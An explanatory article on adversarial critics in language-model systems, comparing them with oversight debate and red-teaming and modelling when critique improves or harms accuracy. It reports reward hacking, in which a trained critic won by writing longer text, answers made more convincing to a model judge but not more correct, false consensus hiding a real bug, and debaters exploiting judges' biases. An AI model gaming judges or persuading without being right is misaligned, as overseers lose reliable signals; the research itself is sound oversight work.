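# Adversarial critics inside language model systems

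## What an adversarial critic does and how its effect is measured

An adversarial critic is a component of an AI system whose only task is to find what is wrong with another component's output. Usually both components are language models, and often they are two copies of one model with different instructions. Developers add critics because language models make plausible-looking mistakes and now produce code and reports faster than people can check them. The idea has human precedents in peer review, auditing and the devil's advocate, but these do not settle whether a critic helps when the reviewer is itself a language model. A critic may catch real errors, but it may also object to correct work, and a system that acts on such objections can end up worse than one with no critic.

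### One output followed through the system

A typical system has a *generator*, which produces the output, and a *critic*, which reads it and writes objections. The generator then revises the output in response, and a *judge* decides what to do with the result. The judge may be a person, another language model or a fixed rule such as "always use the revised version". A rule like that carries some risk. *Refine-n-Judge* (2025) reports a trial in which a model kept rewriting its own answer with no judge to choose between versions. The answers grew wordier, and the ninth beat the sixth in only 40% of comparisons.

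Suppose a user asks for a Python function that returns the average of a list of numbers, and returns `None` if the list is empty. The generator writes:

```python
def average(values):
    return sum(values) / len(values)
```

The function correctly returns 5 for the list [2, 4, 9]. An empty list has length zero, so the division stops the program with an error. A critic given the request and the code may write, "If the list is empty, this divides by zero; the request was to return `None`." The objection is true and identifies the input that causes the failure. The generator adds two lines that return `None` for an empty list, and the judge keeps the new version.

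Now suppose the generator had included those two lines from the start. The function is correct, but a critic told to find a fault may report one anyway. It might object that dividing two whole numbers drops the remainder, which was true in Python 2 but not in Python 3. If the generator complies, it converts every value to a decimal first, which is unnecessary but harmless. A worse objection would be that zeros are missing data and distort the average. Nothing in the request supports this, but a compliant generator would strip zeros from the list, and the function would then incorrectly give the average of [0, 10] as 10 instead of 5.

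*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) describes this kind of error in code reviews, where models infer unstated constraints or speculate about failures without evidence. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026) gives an example from competition mathematics. The generator correctly answered 17. The reviewer rejected the answer with an argument about the nine-point circle, a real theorem that had no bearing on the count, and the generator changed its answer to 7.

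### Critics, neutral checkers and self-revision

An adversarial critic is instructed to lean towards rejecting an output, while a neutral checker is instructed to favor neither verdict. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) studied neutral checkers in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* by giving each model a problem and a proposed solution and having it label the solution "correct" or "incorrect". *No Action Without a NOD* (2026) gives a typical example of an adversarial critic, a "Strict Policy QA Auditor" that must reject a proposed action if it has any flaw and approve it otherwise. A critic in a prosecutor role can never approve, because it must argue against the output whatever an even-handed reading would conclude.

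In practice, checking can easily turn into fault-finding. Jin and Chen asked five models whether Python functions met their written requirements, using more than 700 tasks that each had a correct and a faulty version. One prompt asked only for yes or no. Others also asked for an explanation, or for an explanation and a repair. The models made more misjudgments with these more demanding prompts, finding faults in correct code. A developer who asks a neutral checker to explain its judgments may therefore get something closer to a critic.

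*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) describes two versions of self-revision, both using a single model. In one, the model answers and then revises. In the other, it writes a critique of its answer before revising. An adversarial critic is a separate call with its own instructions, even if the underlying model is the same. The separation may matter. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) cites a measurement by Tsui of 14 models, which often failed to correct errors in their own output but corrected identical errors presented as someone else's work. The average rate of this "blind spot" was 64.5%.

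Adversarial critics are related to debate, in which models argue against each other, and to red-teaming, the deliberate search for situations that make a system fail.

### Design choices

Systems with a critic can differ widely, including in whether the critic runs on the generator's model or on another. A different model might have different blind spots, and Lu and colleagues found that checking across model families helped more than having a model check its own solutions. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) reports more mixed evidence. Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and text. Two reviews by the same model overlapped by about 52% in the errors they found, against 37 to 46% for reviews by different models, so a second model did add some new findings. But a single review by the best of the other models was not significantly better than a single review by the generator's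 own model in a fresh session. The comparison is also tentative because Song's same-model records lack the raw model output.

Designers must also decide what the critic sees. A critic that reads the generator's reasoning may find the step that went wrong, or it may accept the same mistake. The critics in *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations* (2026) receive the generator's full history, including tool results. Song found no significant difference between review within the original conversation and review in a fresh session that contained only the finished work. The fresh reviewer did not see the original request, though, and some errors cannot be recognized without it. For example, no critic could know from the finished work alone that the averaging function should return `None`.

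A critic may review once or over several rounds. The critic in Google's coding agent Jules, for example, reviews each version of the code once and can review again after each revision. Repeated review needs a stopping rule, because a critic instructed to find faults may keep reporting them indefinitely. The manufacturing system in *Physics-Grounded Multi-Agent Architecture for Traceable, Risk-Aware Human-AI Decision Support in Manufacturing* (2026) limits the number of rounds and passes any unresolved case to a person.

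Tools let a critic test its objections and give the judge evidence to check. If the critic can run code, it can call the averaging function with an empty list and attach the error message, which the judge can then reproduce, rather than predict the result from the text alone.

How much power the critic has is probably the design choice with the most direct consequences. Some critics only comment, like the reviewer in *Beyond Corrected Actions* (2026), which responds to each step after it has happened and never blocks or undoes anything. Others can veto the output or replace it outright. Ali (2026), in *Who May Overrule the Agent?*, tested the effect of this choice by applying two rules to the same reviews, with two small models on 96 policy-selection tasks. Under the broad rule, the reviewer's recommendation always took effect. Under the "evidence gate", it took effect only if a program confirmed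 that the original proposal broke a stated constraint and that the replacement did not. With each model, the broad rule replaced 85 of 96 correct proposals with worse ones. The gate changed none of them, as its rule guarantees. On a second set of tasks, however, many proposals were permissible but second-best, and the gate blocked improvements that the broad rule allowed. This lowered the share of best choices by 51 percentage points with one model and 87.5 with the other.

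Finally, a critic may examine a reviewer's assessment instead of the output. In *Adversarial Review* (Qiu and Gill, 2026), a reviewer assesses the code and a critic challenges the review. The two exchange text for up to five rounds, and the generator edits the code only after they finish.

### Detection, false alarms and the threshold between them

Any critic either objects to an output or lets it pass, and the output is either right or wrong, which gives four cases.

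| | Output is wrong | Output is right |
|---|---|---|
| **Critic objects** | Hit | False alarm |
| **Critic lets it pass** | Miss | Correct pass |

The *detection rate* is the share of wrong outputs that the critic objects to, which is hits divided by the sum of hits and misses. The *false alarm rate* is the share of right outputs that it objects to, which is false alarms divided by the sum of false alarms and correct passes. Neither rate means much alone, since a critic that objects to everything has a detection rate of 100% but also a false alarm rate of 100%, so it gives the judge no information.

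Tanveer's experiment shows how the two rates can pull apart. A generator solved 100 olympiad problems and got 52 right and 48 wrong. Reviewers then accepted or rejected the same 100 solutions. A second copy of the generator's own model rejected 41 of the 48 wrong answers, but also 18 of the 52 right ones. A reviewer from another model family rejected only 27 of the wrong answers and a single right one. (The second reviewer's detection rate is a lower bound, since 16% of its reviews broke off at the provider's limit on tokens per minute and counted as acceptances.)

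Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study human observers, separates two reasons why such figures differ. *Discrimination* is how well the critic tells right outputs from wrong ones. The *decision threshold* is how much doubt it takes before the critic objects. With *H* for the detection rate and *F* for the false alarm rate, *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas:

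*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

Here *z* converts a rate into a position on the normal curve. A larger *d′* means the reviewer is better at telling errors from correct work, and a lower *c* means it objects more readily. Tanveer's counts give a *d′* of about 1.5 and a *c* of −0.3 for the same-model reviewer, compared with 2.2 and +1.0 for the reviewer from another family. The same-model reviewer therefore caught more errors because it objected more readily, even though it was worse at telling errors from correct work. The *d′* of 2.2 is only a rough estimate because it rests on one false alarm.

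A critic's threshold (*c*) can also shift while its discrimination (*d′*) barely changes. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, had five models review restaurant recommendations, some correct and some with a planted error, and varied the account they were given of the generator's steps. The reviewers rejected 39% of correct recommendations when given no account and 60% when given a detailed one. Detection stayed between 99% and 100% and *d′* barely changed, while *c* fell from −0.94 to −1.59. Three of the models accounted for most of the shift; the thresholds of the other two, both versions of Claude Opus, hardly changed. The reviewers could always see evidence of each error, so the experiment does not show how they handle hidden errors.

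*LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) points out that two models with equal discrimination can have very different thresholds, and that problems with discrimination and threshold need different remedies. Poor discrimination calls for a better critic or better evidence, whereas a misplaced threshold needs recalibration. The right threshold depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. Chen and colleagues calculate that the detailed account would be worthwhile only if a missed error were about fifteen times as harmful as a false alarm.

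A critic can reject a wrong output for the wrong reason. If it objects to the faulty averaging function on the grounds that division drops the remainder, the empty-list failure may survive the revision. Counting rejections alone would not reveal this, so Chen and colleagues recorded whether each successful rejection named the actual error, and 98% did.

### Four outcomes of revision

Detection matters to the user only through what happens next. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, compares each output before and after revision and sorts the results into four groups:

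| Before | After | In the averaging example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | The generator adds the empty-list check |
| Right | Wrong | The generator strips out zeros |
| Right | Right | The generator changes nothing, or converts values needlessly |
| Wrong | Wrong | The empty-list failure survives the edit |

Only the top two rows change accuracy. The net gain is the difference between them, so it doesn't show how many answers were repaired or spoiled. Zhang studied self-revision, but the same calculation applies to a critic. On 1,319 school mathematics problems, Llama-3.1-8B repaired 381 wrong answers and spoiled 44 right ones, for a net gain of 25.5 percentage points. The model started with 230 right answers, so revision spoiled 19% of them. On a reading test, a larger Llama model repaired 122 answers and spoiled 159, for a small net loss.

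Where there is a separate critic, the outcome depends on the generator's response as well. Tanveer followed every rejection to its result:

| Result of the rejection | Same model (59 rejections) | Other family (28 rejections) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong to right | 9 | 12 |
| Right to wrong | 3 | 0 |
| Unchanged right | 15 | 1 |
| Unchanged wrong | 32 | 15 |

"Unchanged wrong" here includes 23 and 12 cases, respectively, in which the generator replaced one wrong answer with another. The same-model reviewer rejected 18 correct answers, but only three became wrong, because the generator returned the same answer in the other 15 cases. A generator that changed its answers more readily might have lost many more correct ones with the same critic.

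### Objections, confidence and scores

The same counts show why the number of objections is a poor measure. The same-model reviewer objected more than twice as often as the other reviewer but produced fewer repairs. Its six-point gain over no review was not statistically significant. The other reviewer's twelve-point gain was significant, but the difference between the two reviewers was not. A high rejection count can mean that the generator is poor or that the critic rejects too readily. Only the false alarm rate, the share of valid outputs that the critic wrongly rejects, can distinguish the two, and developers do not always know it. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026), which argues for critics with veto power, lists this rate among its open questions.

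A confident transcript is also weak evidence that a review is correct. The weakest reviewer in Tanveer's experiment endorsed a wrong solution in fluent mathematical prose, restating its steps and declaring the answer of 6 correct when the reference answer was 133. Qiu and Gill describe an exchange in which the critic raised a real bug, the reviewer replied with a confident argument that cited no code, and the critic withdrew. The final review recorded agreement and omitted the bug. This is *false consensus*, in which components agree because the procedure pushes them to. Stated confidence does not reliably expose such errors either. In the study by Chen and colleagues, the model most prone to false alarms reported an average confidence of 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected correct work, and 94.9 when it rightly accepted it.

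Approval from another language model doesn't establish that an answer is correct, since that model may respond to surface qualities. When Zhou (2026) trained models against a language-model judge in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, the judge's acceptance rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while the share of correct answers stayed near 0.20.

Showing that a critic improved the output requires comparing the versions from before and after it intervened, using a standard that the models' arguments cannot affect. This is easy for the averaging function, because an evaluator can run both versions on [2, 4, 9], [0, 10] and an empty list, and check whether they return 5, 5 and `None`.

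## How critics differ from debate and red-teaming

Adversarial critics, debate and red-teaming all look for errors by setting one party against another, but they test different things. A critic examines a single output. In an *oversight debate*, two models argue for opposing answers before a judge who could not easily settle the question alone. *Red-teaming* tests a whole system over many inputs.

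| | Adversarial critic | Oversight debate | Red-teaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What it tests** | One output | Two rival claims about one question | A whole system, over many inputs |
| **When** | Before anyone uses the output | While a judge is choosing an answer, often to produce a training signal | Usually before release |
| **Who opposes whom** | The critic opposes the generator's output | Each debater opposes the other | Testers oppose the system |
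| **Who decides** | A person, a model or a fixed rule | A judge with less knowledge or ability than the debaters | Testers or graders, using a definition of failure |
| **Reward** | Often none, only an instruction to find faults | Convincing the judge | Finding failures |
| **Result** | Objections, and perhaps a revised output | A verdict for one answer | A list of failures and the share of attempts that succeeded |

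The averaging function from the earlier example should return `None` for an empty list but divides by zero instead. A critic reads the code and reports the problem, and the generator adds the missing check.

In an oversight debate, one model would claim that the function meets the request and another that it does not. The second model would name the empty list as a counterexample. The first might reply that nobody would average an empty list, and the second could answer by quoting the request. The judge then only has to run the function once on an empty list to see what it does. The debate produces a verdict on the function but does not repair it.

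A red team would test the coding system rather than this function. It would send the system many requests with special conditions, such as empty lists or missing values, and record how often the finished code fails to handle them. It might discover that the system tends to omit the last condition in a long request, a pattern that no review of a single function could reveal. But it would not approve or repair any particular function.

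The difference in rewards also matters, because a debater can convince a judge without being right. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a generator and a critic against each other. The generator's reward was its share of the judge's votes, and the critic's reward was the rest. In early runs with no length limit on critiques, the critic's text grew much longer, and it soon won on almost every problem because the judge favored longer text. A critic that only follows an instruction has no such incentive to persuade the judge, but it also is not penalized for raising a false objection.

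### Two procedures called debate

The word "debate" also refers to a different procedure, *answer-revising debate*, in which several models answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own before the system takes a final answer, often by majority vote. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, distinguishes this procedure, which is meant to improve the answers, from oversight debate, which helps a judge assess them.

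Participants in an oversight debate normally keep their sides, because the judge learns from their opposing arguments. In an answer-revising debate, participants are supposed to change their minds when they see a better argument. For example, three models might each write an averaging function, and one that forgot to handle an empty list could copy the check from the other two. But if two of the models forgot the check, they could also persuade the third to delete it.

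Evidence for oversight debate is therefore not evidence for answer-revising debate, or vice versa. Experiments on oversight debate measure how often the judge picks the right answer, whereas experiments on answer-revising debate measure how often the group's final answer is right. Participants in answer-revising debate don't always change their answers; in Qian's study of opinion questions, they kept their original choice in over 90% of comparisons. A system with a critic resembles both kinds of debate, because the generator may revise its output, as in answer-revising debate, and a separate judge may decide whether to keep the revision, as in oversight debate.

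### Why the judge may need to check only one point

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed oversight debate as a way to train AI systems whose work is too difficult for people to judge directly. Two models each state an answer and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which model gave the most true and useful information, and training rewards the winner. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If that holds, each model's best strategy is to tell the truth as convincingly as it can.

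Debate depends on the judge being able to check one disputed point without checking the whole argument. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with counting prime numbers. In a small version of their example, Alice claims there are seven primes up to 16, when there are six. She must also say how many are in each half of the range, and the two figures must add up to seven. She says there are four up to 8, which is true, and three from 9 to 16, which is false. Bob disputes the false figure, so Alice has to divide that range in the same way. After three more divisions, they disagree only about whether 15 is prime, and the judge can see that it is not. The judge has only had to add some small numbers and test one candidate, without counting the primes. Even for a range up to a million, about 20 divisions are enough.

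Testing a single number gives evidence about the whole count only because Bob chose which number to test. A strong opponent attacks the weakest part of an argument, so if that part holds up, the rest probably does too. If Bob cannot tell which half is false, Alice's wrong total may stand. The same limit applies to critics. A failed objection is evidence that the averaging function is correct only if the critic would have found a better objection had there been one, although one confirmed objection is enough to show that the function is faulty.

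Irving and colleagues also give a mathematical version of the argument. A judge limited to fast computations can check any answer that comes with a short proof, which covers the problems in the class NP. If two debaters play perfectly and have enough rounds, the same judge can decide any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Most computer scientists believe PSPACE is much larger than NP. The theorem assumes that the judge follows its procedure without error, and Irving and colleagues describe the result as an analogy, not a prediction about real models. In a small first experiment, two agents competed to convince an image classifier that could see only a few pixels of a handwritten digit. With six pixels, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

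Bob could always find Alice's false half by counting primes, but arguments in ordinary language may not divide so neatly, and an honest debater may have no comparable way to find the flaw in a long chain of reasoning. A debater defending a false answer can build an argument so long and complicated that the honest debater has no short rebuttal. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes this problem of *obfuscated arguments*, which Barnes and Christiano identified in 2020. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) mentions a newer form of debate, prover-estimator debate, that aims to reduce this risk.

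### Consultancy and the lone critic

To test whether opposition helps a judge, experimenters need a comparison without it. Many use *consultancy*, in which one model argues for an assigned answer and nobody argues back, although the judge can usually ask questions. In the standard design, the consultant must defend the wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that a person deciding whether to accept a single model's answer is in a similar position to the judge. It also reports that in earlier consultancy experiments, human judges made many of their errors because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

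A lone critic is like a consultant who must argue that the output is wrong. The judge can read the output, but nobody answers the critic's objections unless the generator gets a turn to reply. The resemblance is strongest for a prosecutor, a critic that must always object. If the generator is right 90% of the time, a prosecutor argues for a false claim 90% of the time, compared with 50% in the standard consultancy experiment. A critic that can approve the output is closer to *open consultancy*, in which the consultant chooses which answer to defend, and the critic argues for a false claim only when it is mistaken.

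The comparison can also favor the critic. A generator that explains why its own answer is correct is an unopposed consultant, and a critic adds the opposing argument. Whether the judge gets a more balanced picture depends on which sides present arguments and whether each can respond to the other.

### Experiments with information hidden from the judge

The best-known results for oversight debate come from experiments in which the debaters could read something that the judge could not. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used questions about science-fiction stories, typically about 7,000 tokens long. The judge saw a question and two possible answers but not the story. Over three rounds, the debaters argued for opposite answers and could quote the story, while a program marked which quotations were genuine. Judges chose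 the right answer at these rates:

| Help available to the judge | Model judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

A model judge that could read the story was right 92.5% of the time, so debate closed much, but not all, of the gap. When Khan and colleagues selected arguments for persuasiveness, more persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made it less accurate. A lone critic may likewise do more damage as it gets better at arguing, since nobody can reply to it.

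The experiment relied on verified quotations. Khan and colleagues point out that without them, a debater defending the wrong answer could invent a story in which that answer was right. Their judges also read whole transcripts, so the experiment did not test the stricter procedure that Irving and colleagues proposed, in which the outcome depends on one small point.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the benefit extended to other kinds of question, using nine tasks with 128 questions each. Gemini Pro 1.5 argued, and four models, including itself, judged. Debate beat consultancy with assigned sides on every task, but it did not consistently beat having the judge answer the question alone.

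Debate helped every judge except the weakest when only the debaters could read the source article. Results were mixed on text questions, including mathematics and logic, where the judge had the same information as the debaters. GPT-3.5 judged somewhat more accurately after a debate than on its own, and Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no significant difference. Gemini Pro 1.5, judging debates between copies of itself, did worse than when it answered directly. Even on the article questions, judges did best when they could read the article. Much of debate's advantage in these experiments may therefore have come from giving the judge evidence rather than improving its reasoning. The tasks without hidden information are the closer comparison for critics, because a critic usually reviews work that the judge can also read.

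Consultancy is also easy to beat, as Kenton, Siegel and colleagues acknowledge, because the consultant defends a wrong answer half the time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that other researchers have criticized consultancy with assigned sides as a benchmark. The comparison is fairer when the consultant can choose its answer, and judges then found consultants equally convincing whether the chosen answer was right or wrong. When another model had to oppose that answer, judges became much better at rejecting wrong answers but also rejected more right ones, the same tradeoff between detection and false alarms that makes critics hard to evaluate.

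### Later results with stronger models and human judges

More recent experiments suggest that debate can help people even when no document is hidden from them. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged factual claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after a consultancy.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran five experiments with 507 participants on scientific and technical subjects that most people know little about. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides. About half the participants began with a false general belief about the subject, which let the researchers test whether debate corrected it. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate but did not improve after consultancy (51.3% before and 48.8% after).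 The debate result is encouraging but modest, since guessing would give 50%. The two groups also started ten points apart, which makes their changes harder to compare.

Carro and colleagues found less consistent results when models acted as judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90% after debate, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. The much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. These judges had not been told to hold a particular belief. A developer who replaces a human judge with a model therefore cannot assume that the benefit will carry over.

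Elasky and colleagues offer a possible explanation for such differences. Their experiment is also the closest of these to a system with a critic. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a critic said whether it agreed. A weaker model that could see the full problem then judged the solution. The critic did not have to object, so its role was closer to checking the solution than arguing against it.

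Across five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge, debate improved the judge's macro-F1, a score that weights right and wrong solutions equally, in three and made no difference in two. The gains over consultancy ranged from about 7 to 16 percentage points. Most of the improvement came from judging wrong solutions more accurately. In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right from wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's claims itself.

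In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge and seemed to make the judge less careful. In a sample of correct verdicts by the smaller gpt-oss model, the judge had done its own checking 67% to 82% of the time without a critic, but only 16% to 31% with one. The judge often summarized what the critic had said instead of testing it, so the extra reviewer made the decision look better tested when it had been tested less. Because they studied only five pairings, Elasky and colleagues treat their explanation as a hypothesis. The successful pairings were also the most capable ones, so general ability could account for some of the difference.

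In this experiment, a single critique gave the judge almost all the benefit of debate, and further argument added nothing measurable. In the successful pairings, verdicts with and without rebuttals agreed in 94% to 99% of cases. This partly answers the worry that a lone critic is merely a consultant. One unanswered critique can be enough if the critic is allowed to approve the output and the judge can check its objections. The finding may not apply to a critic in a prosecutor role, or to questions where the judge has nothing to check the critic's claims against.

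### What red-teaming measures

Red-teaming comes from American military simulations of the 1960s, in which one group played the enemy. It later spread to computer security, where organizations hire testers to attempt break-ins. Testers of AI systems look for inputs that lead to dangerous, false or otherwise unacceptable behavior. They often report an *attack success rate*, the share of their attempts that made the system fail. Readers can easily confuse this with a critic's detection rate.

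In an invented example, a red team sends a coding system 200 requests with unusual conditions, and the generator writes 50 faulty functions. The critic catches 20 of them, the generator repairs those, and the other 30 reach the user. The red team's attack success rate is 30 out of 200, or 15%, while the critic's detection rate is 20 out of 50, or 40%.

The attack success rate measures the generator and critic together, so a better generator would lower it even if the critic stayed the same. A critic that blocked every function would lower it to zero, because the rate does not count false alarms. The rate also depends on the testers' skill and persistence, so a low rate may reflect a robust system or weak testing. It does not predict how often the system fails in ordinary use, because testers choose difficult requests. For the same reason, the 40% detection rate could be much higher for everyday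 mistakes.

A red team can also test the critic itself. It might show the critic correct and faulty versions of the averaging function, vary how it presents them without changing what the code does, and see whether the verdicts change. The testers would need to count both the faulty functions that now pass and the correct ones that the critic now rejects. Such a test could uncover weaknesses like the one Chen and colleagues found, where a detailed account of the generator's steps led reviewers to reject more correct recommendations.

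Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, applied this idea to human judges. They generated debates about detective stories with known culprits, then altered one side's arguments to exploit a common bias, such as a preference for longer or more technical language. The facts of the story stayed the same, and the altered side was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. Among 369 participants, the changes moved verdicts toward the altered side by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2).

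Liu and colleagues kept only debates in which the change had already swayed at least one of six model judges, so the estimate describes arguments chosen for their power to mislead, not typical ones. None of the four biases had a statistically significant effect by itself. The researchers also left the other side's speeches unchanged, so these still answered the original arguments. Hearing a second side did not fully protect the participants, but an opponent who could respond to the altered version might have exposed some of the manipulation.

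### What each method misses

A critic can overlook an error for the same reason that the generator made it, particularly if both are copies of one model. It also cannot find failures on requests that nobody has made yet. Debate lets a debater answer a false objection, but if neither debater notices the empty-list failure, the judge has no dispute to settle. Debate may also fail when both answers are wrong, or when the judge prefers the better-presented side. Red-teaming can reveal patterns across many requests, but it does not check the outputs that users receive afterward, and a search that finds no failures does not show that none exist.

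Developers can combine the methods to cover some of these gaps. Before release, a red team could look for requests that produce faulty code and turn each failure into a test case for the critic. Developers could also check, as Elasky and colleagues recommend, whether the critic outperforms the judge and whether the judge verifies what the critic says. After release, the critic would review each output and support its objections with evidence, such as an input that makes the function fail. A debate would be worthwhile mainly when the generator disputes an objection and the judge cannot settle it by running the code. None of these experiments tested the full combination, so its benefit remains an assumption.

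A human judge's confidence may help identify the cases that need more work. When Khan and colleagues set aside verdicts given with less than 75% confidence, 65% of the questions remained, and the judges were right on 94% of them. Carro and colleagues also found that more confident verdicts tended to be more accurate, but accuracy reached only 75% even after they set aside almost three-quarters of the verdicts.

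Critics and debates can also expose mistakes in the tests that developers use to measure them. While running debates on BigCodeBench, a set of programming problems, Elasky and colleagues found cases where the tests did not match the written instructions, and used them to build a corrected version. Such mismatches can distort a critic's measured performance. For example, if the tests for the averaging function wrongly expected zero for an empty list, the evaluation would record a false alarm when a critic correctly called for `None`, as the request specified.

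## Theory of when a critic helps or harms

The same critic can improve a weak generator's results and worsen a strong one's. A stronger generator makes fewer errors for the critic to find and produces more correct outputs for it to spoil, so a critic whose behavior stays fixed does less good and more harm as the generator improves. A short formula shows when the harm outweighs the good.

### Accuracy after one round of revision

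The formula has five quantities. The generator's accuracy, *p*, is the share of its answers that are right before review. The critic flags, or objects to, wrong answers at the detection rate *d* and right answers at the false alarm rate *f*. When the generator revises a flagged answer, *r* is the chance that it repairs a wrong one and *b* is the chance that it spoils a right one.

An output can end up right in two ways. It may have started right and survived. Such an output is lost only if the critic flags it and the generator then spoils it, so the surviving share is *p*(1 − *fb*). Or it may have started wrong, in which case the critic must flag it and the generator must repair it, which adds (1 − *p*)*dr*. Together:

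accuracy after revision = *p*(1 − *fb*) + (1 − *p*)*dr*

Suppose the critic flags 60% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones, and the generator repairs half of the flagged wrong answers and spoils 30% of the flagged right ones (*d* = 0.6, *f* = 0.2, *r* = 0.5, *b* = 0.3). For 1,000 outputs, the results are:

| | Generator 70% accurate | Generator 95% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Right before review | 700 | 950 |
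| Wrong outputs that the critic flags | 180 | 30 |
| Right outputs that the critic flags | 140 | 190 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 56% | 14% |
| Repairs | 90 | 15 |
| Right outputs spoiled | 42 | 57 |
| Right after revision | 748 | 908 |

The critic raises the first generator's accuracy from 70% to 74.8% and lowers the second's from 95% to 90.8%. It distinguishes right outputs from wrong ones equally well in both columns. But with the stronger generator, about six in seven of its objections are false, because right outputs far outnumber wrong ones.

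Repairs and losses cancel when (1 − *p*)*dr* = *pfb*, so the break-even accuracy is *dr*/(*dr* + *fb*). Here that is 0.3/0.36, or about 83%. This critic helps any generator that is right less often than that and harms any that is right more often.

Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, writes the same condition as a multiplier. The share of wrong answers that the system repairs must exceed the share of right answers that it spoils by a factor of *p*/(1 − *p*), which is 3 at 75% accuracy and 19 at 95%. A system can repair at most all of its errors, so a 95% accurate generator cannot gain from a critic that spoils more than 1/19 of its right answers, or about 5.3%. The critic in the example spoils 6%, so accuracy would fall to 94.3% even if the critic caught every error and the generator repaired them all.

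A published result comes close to the second column. Reitich reanalyzes an experiment in which GPT-4 reviewed its own answers to 200 school mathematics problems and went from 191 right to 183. Only nine answers were wrong at the start, so the published totals establish only that the model changed between eight and 17 answers from right to wrong. In another version, the procedure left alone every answer already known to be right, and the score rose to 195, so the model corrected four answers and made none wrong.

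*Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (Polat, Kurban and colleagues, 2026) derives an equivalent formula for error rates. The checker is a program that compares a model's claims with chemical databases and, when a claim fails, gives the model the correct value. Models stated the wrong molecular formula 22% of the time. The checker caught 82% of these errors and the models repaired 97% of those it caught, which implies a remaining error rate of 4.5% if false alarms did no damage. The observed rate was 4%. Because the rates came from the same runs, this match tests the arithmetic more than the formula's ability to predict new results. The formula implies that checking can only hurt a generator that is already almost perfect, and there were small losses when frontier models answered questions about physical constants.

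### Blocking instead of revising

A critic can also withhold the outputs it flags and leave the rest alone. Repair and spoiling then drop out, and the accuracy of the released outputs is:

*p*(1 − *f*) / [*p*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)]

With the same *d* and *f*, the critic releases 680 of the weaker generator's 1,000 outputs, of which 560 are right, so accuracy among released outputs rises from 70% to about 82%. It releases 780 of the stronger generator's 1,000 outputs, of which 760 are right, so accuracy rises from 95% to about 97%. Blocking doubles the ratio of right to wrong answers in both cases, because 80% of right answers get through but only 40% of wrong ones. By this measure, the critic helps at any starting accuracy, provided that it flags wrong answers more often than right ones.

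With the stronger generator, the critic blocks 30 wrong answers but also 190 right ones, so users get 760 right answers instead of 950. That might be sensible for bank transfers, where a mistake is expensive and a person can review the blocked cases, but it would be a poor choice for a system that suggests film titles.

The system could also have the generator retry until the critic accepts an answer. Lu and colleagues call the resulting improvement *verifier gain*, the accuracy of the accepted answers minus the generator's own accuracy. They compared this figure with the improvement from actual retries for 144 generator-critic pairs, and it predicted that improvement better with up to ten attempts than with three.

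Retries work only if the generator sometimes gets the question right. If it always makes the same mistake, the critic in the example will still accept the wrong answer after two or three attempts on average, because it passes 40% of wrong answers. If the generator answered every question either always correctly or always incorrectly, unlimited retries would bring accuracy back down to 70%. Polat and colleagues saw both situations. Choosing among eight attempts worked well for formation energies, which the models had seen but recalled unreliably. It failed for the formula of a rare compound that a model had never learned, because none of the eight attempts contained it.

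### Where the assumptions fail

The revision formula is exact for outputs that someone has graded before and after review. It becomes a prediction, and can be wrong, when a developer measures the rates in one setting and assumes they hold in another.

The rates in the example are within the range researchers have observed. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026), ten coding agents that checked their own work caught 61% of their wrong solutions and repaired 49% of those they caught. *LEDGE* (2026) gives a figure for *b* from image generation, where editing spoiled 23 of the 65 correct images (35%) that the critic chose to change. But the rates vary widely. The repair rate alone ranged from 24% to 76% across the ten agents.

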